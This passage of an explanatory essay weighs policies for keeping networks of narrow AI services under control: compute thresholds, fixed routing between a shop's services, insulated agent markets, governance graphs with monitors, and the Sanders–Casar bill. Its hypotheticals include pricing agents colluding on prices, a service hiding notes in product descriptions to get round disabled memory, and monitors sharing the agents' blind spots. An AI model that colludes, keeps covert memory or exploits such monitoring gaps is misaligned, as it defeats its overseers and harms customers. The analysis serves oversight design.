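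| £33 | 240 | £3,120 |
| £36 | 180 | £2,880 |

The script sets the price at £33 and queries the predictor again the next day. Together, the script and the predictor form a narrow agent. A script that could query the predictor about any action, and carry that action out, would make a much more general agent from the same predictor. Removing agency from the predictor therefore doesn't determine what may query it and act on its answers. In the uses Bengio and colleagues have in mind, either human researchers do this or the predictor checks an AI agent that does its own coordinating.

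To check an agent, the predictor would estimate the chance that a proposed action will cause harm, and software would block the action if the chance was too high. The cut-off has to take into account how many actions the agent will take. If the cut-off is 1% and each of 1,000 actions carries an independent 0.5% chance of harm, the software will allow all of them. The chance that at least one will cause harm is then 99.3%.

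### Thresholds for training compute

Lawmakers often limit models by the amount of computation used to train them, because developers can measure it before anyone tests the model. Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts by default as posing "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It uses the same number to define the "advanced AI" whose development it would pause.

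These thresholds apply to one model at a time, so they don't cover a collection of smaller ones. Training a hundred models with 2 × 10²⁴ operations each would take 2 × 10²⁶ in total, twenty times the threshold, but each model would use only a fifth of the threshold.

Compute thresholds could also miss the coordinator. Sakana AI's Conductor has 7 billion parameters. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token of training text, so training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, a sixteenth of the threshold. The Conductor's best workers are much larger models, which a threshold would probably catch. But if somebody connected a small coordinator to small workers, every part would fall below the legal threshold.

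A limit on the total compute of all the connected models wouldn't work very well either. The shop would exceed it as soon as its owner subscribed to a large chatbot, even if she used it only to write letters. The total also doesn't distinguish a hundred payroll services from a hundred services that can design one another.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the model's autonomy, how well it learns new tasks and which tools it can use. Officials could therefore consider a small orchestrator's connections, but the legal duties would still fall on the model's developer, not on the shop's owner who made the connections.

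Thresholds are more useful if Barnett is right that most services will run on a few very large models, but regulators would still have to find out what customers had built with those models.

### Limits on connections

The shop's six services have 15 possible pairwise links. The owner could require her own approval for every message sent along them. With 20 messages a day on each link, she would have 300 to approve, which would take two and a half hours a day at 30 seconds each.

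An owner who approves every handover is at least part of the coordinator, but approving is a smaller job than copying and pasting the messages herself. She used to choose what to pass on, but now she sees only the handovers that a service proposes. No service would propose sending a remark about dockers to the pricing service, so she would never get to approve it. If she adds a component that is good at proposing such handovers, that component does the difficult part of the coordinating, even though she still approves every handover.

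This limit usually fails because she stops reading the orders she approves. Her approval times would show this, since nobody can read an order and its reasons in two seconds.

Fixed routing takes much less of her time. A programmer writes down which service may send what to which, and the software follows the list until a person changes it. An inspector can read the list, whereas a learned router may change every time its supplier retrains it. The inspector has to follow whole paths, though, as well as counting links. Suppose the list allows only these four:

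1. Translation may send messages to replies.
2. Replies may send messages to deliveries.
3. Deliveries may send messages to purchasing.
4. Purchasing may send messages to pricing.

Eleven of the 15 pairs have no direct link, but something in a customer's email could still affect a price by passing through three other services. Whether it does depends on what each link can carry. A sentence about dockers can't get through if the deliveries service may send purchasing only an order number and a date, but nearly anything can if it may also send free text. The programmer should therefore limit the form of the messages too.

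Such a system will miss the next television chef, as it missed the last one. The owner will notice this before she notices any safety benefit, and she will be tempted to add exceptions. A list that grows from four links to eleven in a year is a clear warning sign, and so is a box marked "other" that the services have started to fill in.

She could also forbid the services to share memory across tasks. This keeps their episodes short, which Drexler's safety case depends on. It also makes the shop somewhat less convenient, because a customer who writes twice about the same parcel has to explain everything again. And the services can't learn from the last strike unless a person writes a new rule.

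A business needs records, and an AI service can use them as memory. If the pricing service can edit a product's description, it can store notes there for later use, even if the programmer has switched off its built-in memory. A stock count is much safer because it can only contain a number. The owner can check for such notes by restoring an earlier day's descriptions and seeing whether the service makes different decisions.

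### Markets and institutions for agents

Nobody can list the links in a network where thousands of companies' agents find and hire one another, the way a shop owner can list hers. *Distributional AGI Safety*, the Google DeepMind paper on patchwork AGI, therefore proposes rules for the marketplace where agents meet. It notes that people who build a modular general system on purpose could at least add safeguards as they go. A network that becomes general by accident has no designer to add them, so the marketplace has to provide them.

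The proposal has four layers: the design of the market, basic safety requirements for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. The market is meant to be *insulated*, that is, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. It can be completely closed or partly open. Agents get outside information through approved gateways instead of browsing freely. When they try to run code, move money or write to someone outside, a person should check the result before it affects the real world.

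A closed market would be useless to the shop, which needs real pans. In a partly open one, its purchasing agent might collect offers from the agents of five foundries, and the owner would check the order before it went out. The agents would coordinate mostly through prices, though the paper also allows for orchestrators. This proposal addresses what may coordinate the services more directly than the others do, but it is permissive, since it lets the network become general as long as it stays within the market's boundaries.

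The gateway is hard to design. With an approved feed of shipping notices, the purchasing agent would have learned about the strike at Le Havre only after the port announced it. The customer's email had the news earlier, but a gateway that lets in any email lets in almost anything. Human checking also takes a lot of labor. If a market produces 10,000 outside actions a day and each takes a minute to check, it needs about 21 people working eight-hour days. Its operators will want to check only a sample, so a busy market may be much less insulated than its design specifies. One way to detect this would be to compare the number of actions that leave the market with the number its checkers could have read.

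No single layer in the paper's proposal is meant to be sufficient, so the defence depends on the layers failing in largely unrelated ways. Suppose each of the four misses 10% of harmful plans. If the misses are independent, one harmful plan in 10,000 gets past them all. But if 5% of harmful plans exploit a weakness that all the layers share, at least 500 in 10,000 get through. The layers could easily share such a weakness if the monitoring software runs on the same foundation models as the agents. The paper says that agents may be copies of one model and treats this as helpful, because copies are less likely to work against each other. For a layered defence, it is also a reason to have different models, or people, do the checking.

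*Institutional AI*, published in January 2026 by a different group, builds on this proposal. Pierucci and colleagues would use a *governance graph* to prevent collusion that auditing each agent separately would miss. The graph formally describes who can act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how the system records and reviews evidence. Monitors watch the agents, and rewards and penalties are meant to make following the rules each agent's best option. The network that enforces the rules can include people and AI agents.

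The penalties have to make keeping prices high less profitable than competing. When the two pricing services kept the price of a pan high, each shop made £500 a week, compared with £400 when the shops competed. If a monitor detects the high price in 5% of weeks, a £2,000 fine would cost each shop an average of £100 a week, which only cancels out the gain, so the fine has to be larger than that.

Monitors also make mistakes. Two shops may charge the same high price because the foundry has raised its own. Let *q* be the chance of a fine in a week when the services collude, *r* the chance in a week when they don't, and *F* the fine. Competing is better when

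(*q* − *r*) × *F* > £100.

If *q* is 5% and *r* is 3%, the fine has to exceed £5,000. An honest shop would then lose an average of £150 of its £400 weekly profit to mistaken fines. A more accurate monitor would help far more than a larger fine.

Of these proposals, the governance graph specifies most precisely who may do what, since a component can have the role of coordinator with stated powers. It is meant to control how a capable collection behaves, not to keep the collection narrow. That is reasonable when the agents belong to different companies, whereas the owner of a single shop could simply remove a link.

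### Limits on the whole

A limit on the whole system applies to the result, whichever services produce it. The shop's owner might allow her software to spend at most £3,000 a month and forbid it to sign contracts. It could then order 120 pans to cover the predicted shortage, for £2,400, but not the six-month reserve, for £31,200. The limit would hold even if she had misunderstood how the services worked together. It wouldn't prevent collusion over prices, because raising a price doesn't spend money.

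Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a limit of this kind for AI in general. His essay Keep the Future Human (2025) defines AGI by its autonomy (it can act independently), generality (it has broad scope and can adapt) and intelligence (it is good at cognitive tasks). He would let people build systems that are high in one or two of these properties, with more care for those that have two. He would not allow systems that are high in all three until people can guarantee that they are secure.

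This fits collections better than a compute threshold does, but only if inspectors apply it to the whole collection. A pricing agent may be autonomous but not general, and a chatbot that answers questions may be general but hardly autonomous. If a developer connects them to a very accurate forecasting service, the collection may have all three properties even though no component does. Because all three properties are matters of degree, somebody also has to decide how much of each is too much.

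Aguirre does address coordination by requiring that the composite systems he recommends stay under strict human control. His proposal depends heavily on that condition, because a collection that is already general and capable lacks only autonomy, which its owner can add by connecting a personal agent such as Muse. A strict version of the rule might therefore take away products that millions of people use, which makes it much harder to introduce now than when Aguirre wrote the essay.

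The Sanders–Casar bill would limit a system's capabilities. It defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece. The six it lists include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying one's own functions.

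Whether the bill covers a collection of services depends on what counts as one system. The trait about AI research describes the starting point of Drexler's model. If officials treat the services as one system, the bill bans comprehensive AI services at the first step. Many services would pass if officials treated them separately, although one that was very good at finding better network designs might still "greatly accelerate" research. The trait about modifying one's own functions is ambiguous in the same way. No service in Drexler's model modifies itself, but the collection changes what it can do every time it builds another service.

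In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary issued before the bill's text, Sanders and Casar also include systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach a superintelligent level. Wording like that would suit collections of narrow services, because a missing connection between services is one of the easiest things to add. It would also make a company responsible for connections that nobody had made yet.

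Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against *recursive self-improvement*, or AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Reason connects his proposal with an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A narrower ban would have to define recursive self-improvement, and if the definition covered only a system that improves itself, a laboratory could comply by dividing the work among services that improve one another.

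Reason's main objection is that the ban would cover AI that people already use. The bill's sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. Since the bill forbids possessing or deploying a system with a listed trait, it might cover the shop's translator if it runs on such a model, however narrow the translator's job and connections are. Someone worried about hidden general capability would see this as an advantage, because the ban would apply regardless of how a product is labeled. But the shop and thousands of other businesses would have to find new suppliers.

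The bill's reported provisions don't cover what may coordinate several lawful systems. Once the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its rules, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. A customer who connects three approved systems doesn't develop a new model, so it isn't clear who would have to apply. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives, which might catch some of these combinations later. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

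### How size affects the choice

For the shop, limiting connections is the best trade-off. The owner can allow four or five fixed links that carry only numbers, dates and product codes, and read every customer's email herself in translation. At 50 emails a day and 20 seconds each, this would take her about 17 minutes. She might miss the remark about the dockers on a busy morning, but a general model might miss it too. The £3,000 spending limit has almost no downside for her, and it protects her if a supplier replaces one of the services with something broader without telling her.

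A platform that receives a million messages a day would need nearly 700 people to read them at the same speed. It could use fixed links between services and accept that it will miss surprises, as a payroll company might. If its customers expect it to handle surprises, it will probably use a general model to read the messages, and narrowing the other services will then achieve much less. The most important limits for such a platform are on what the model can access, what instructions it can send to the other services, and how much the whole collection can spend or change before a person checks it.
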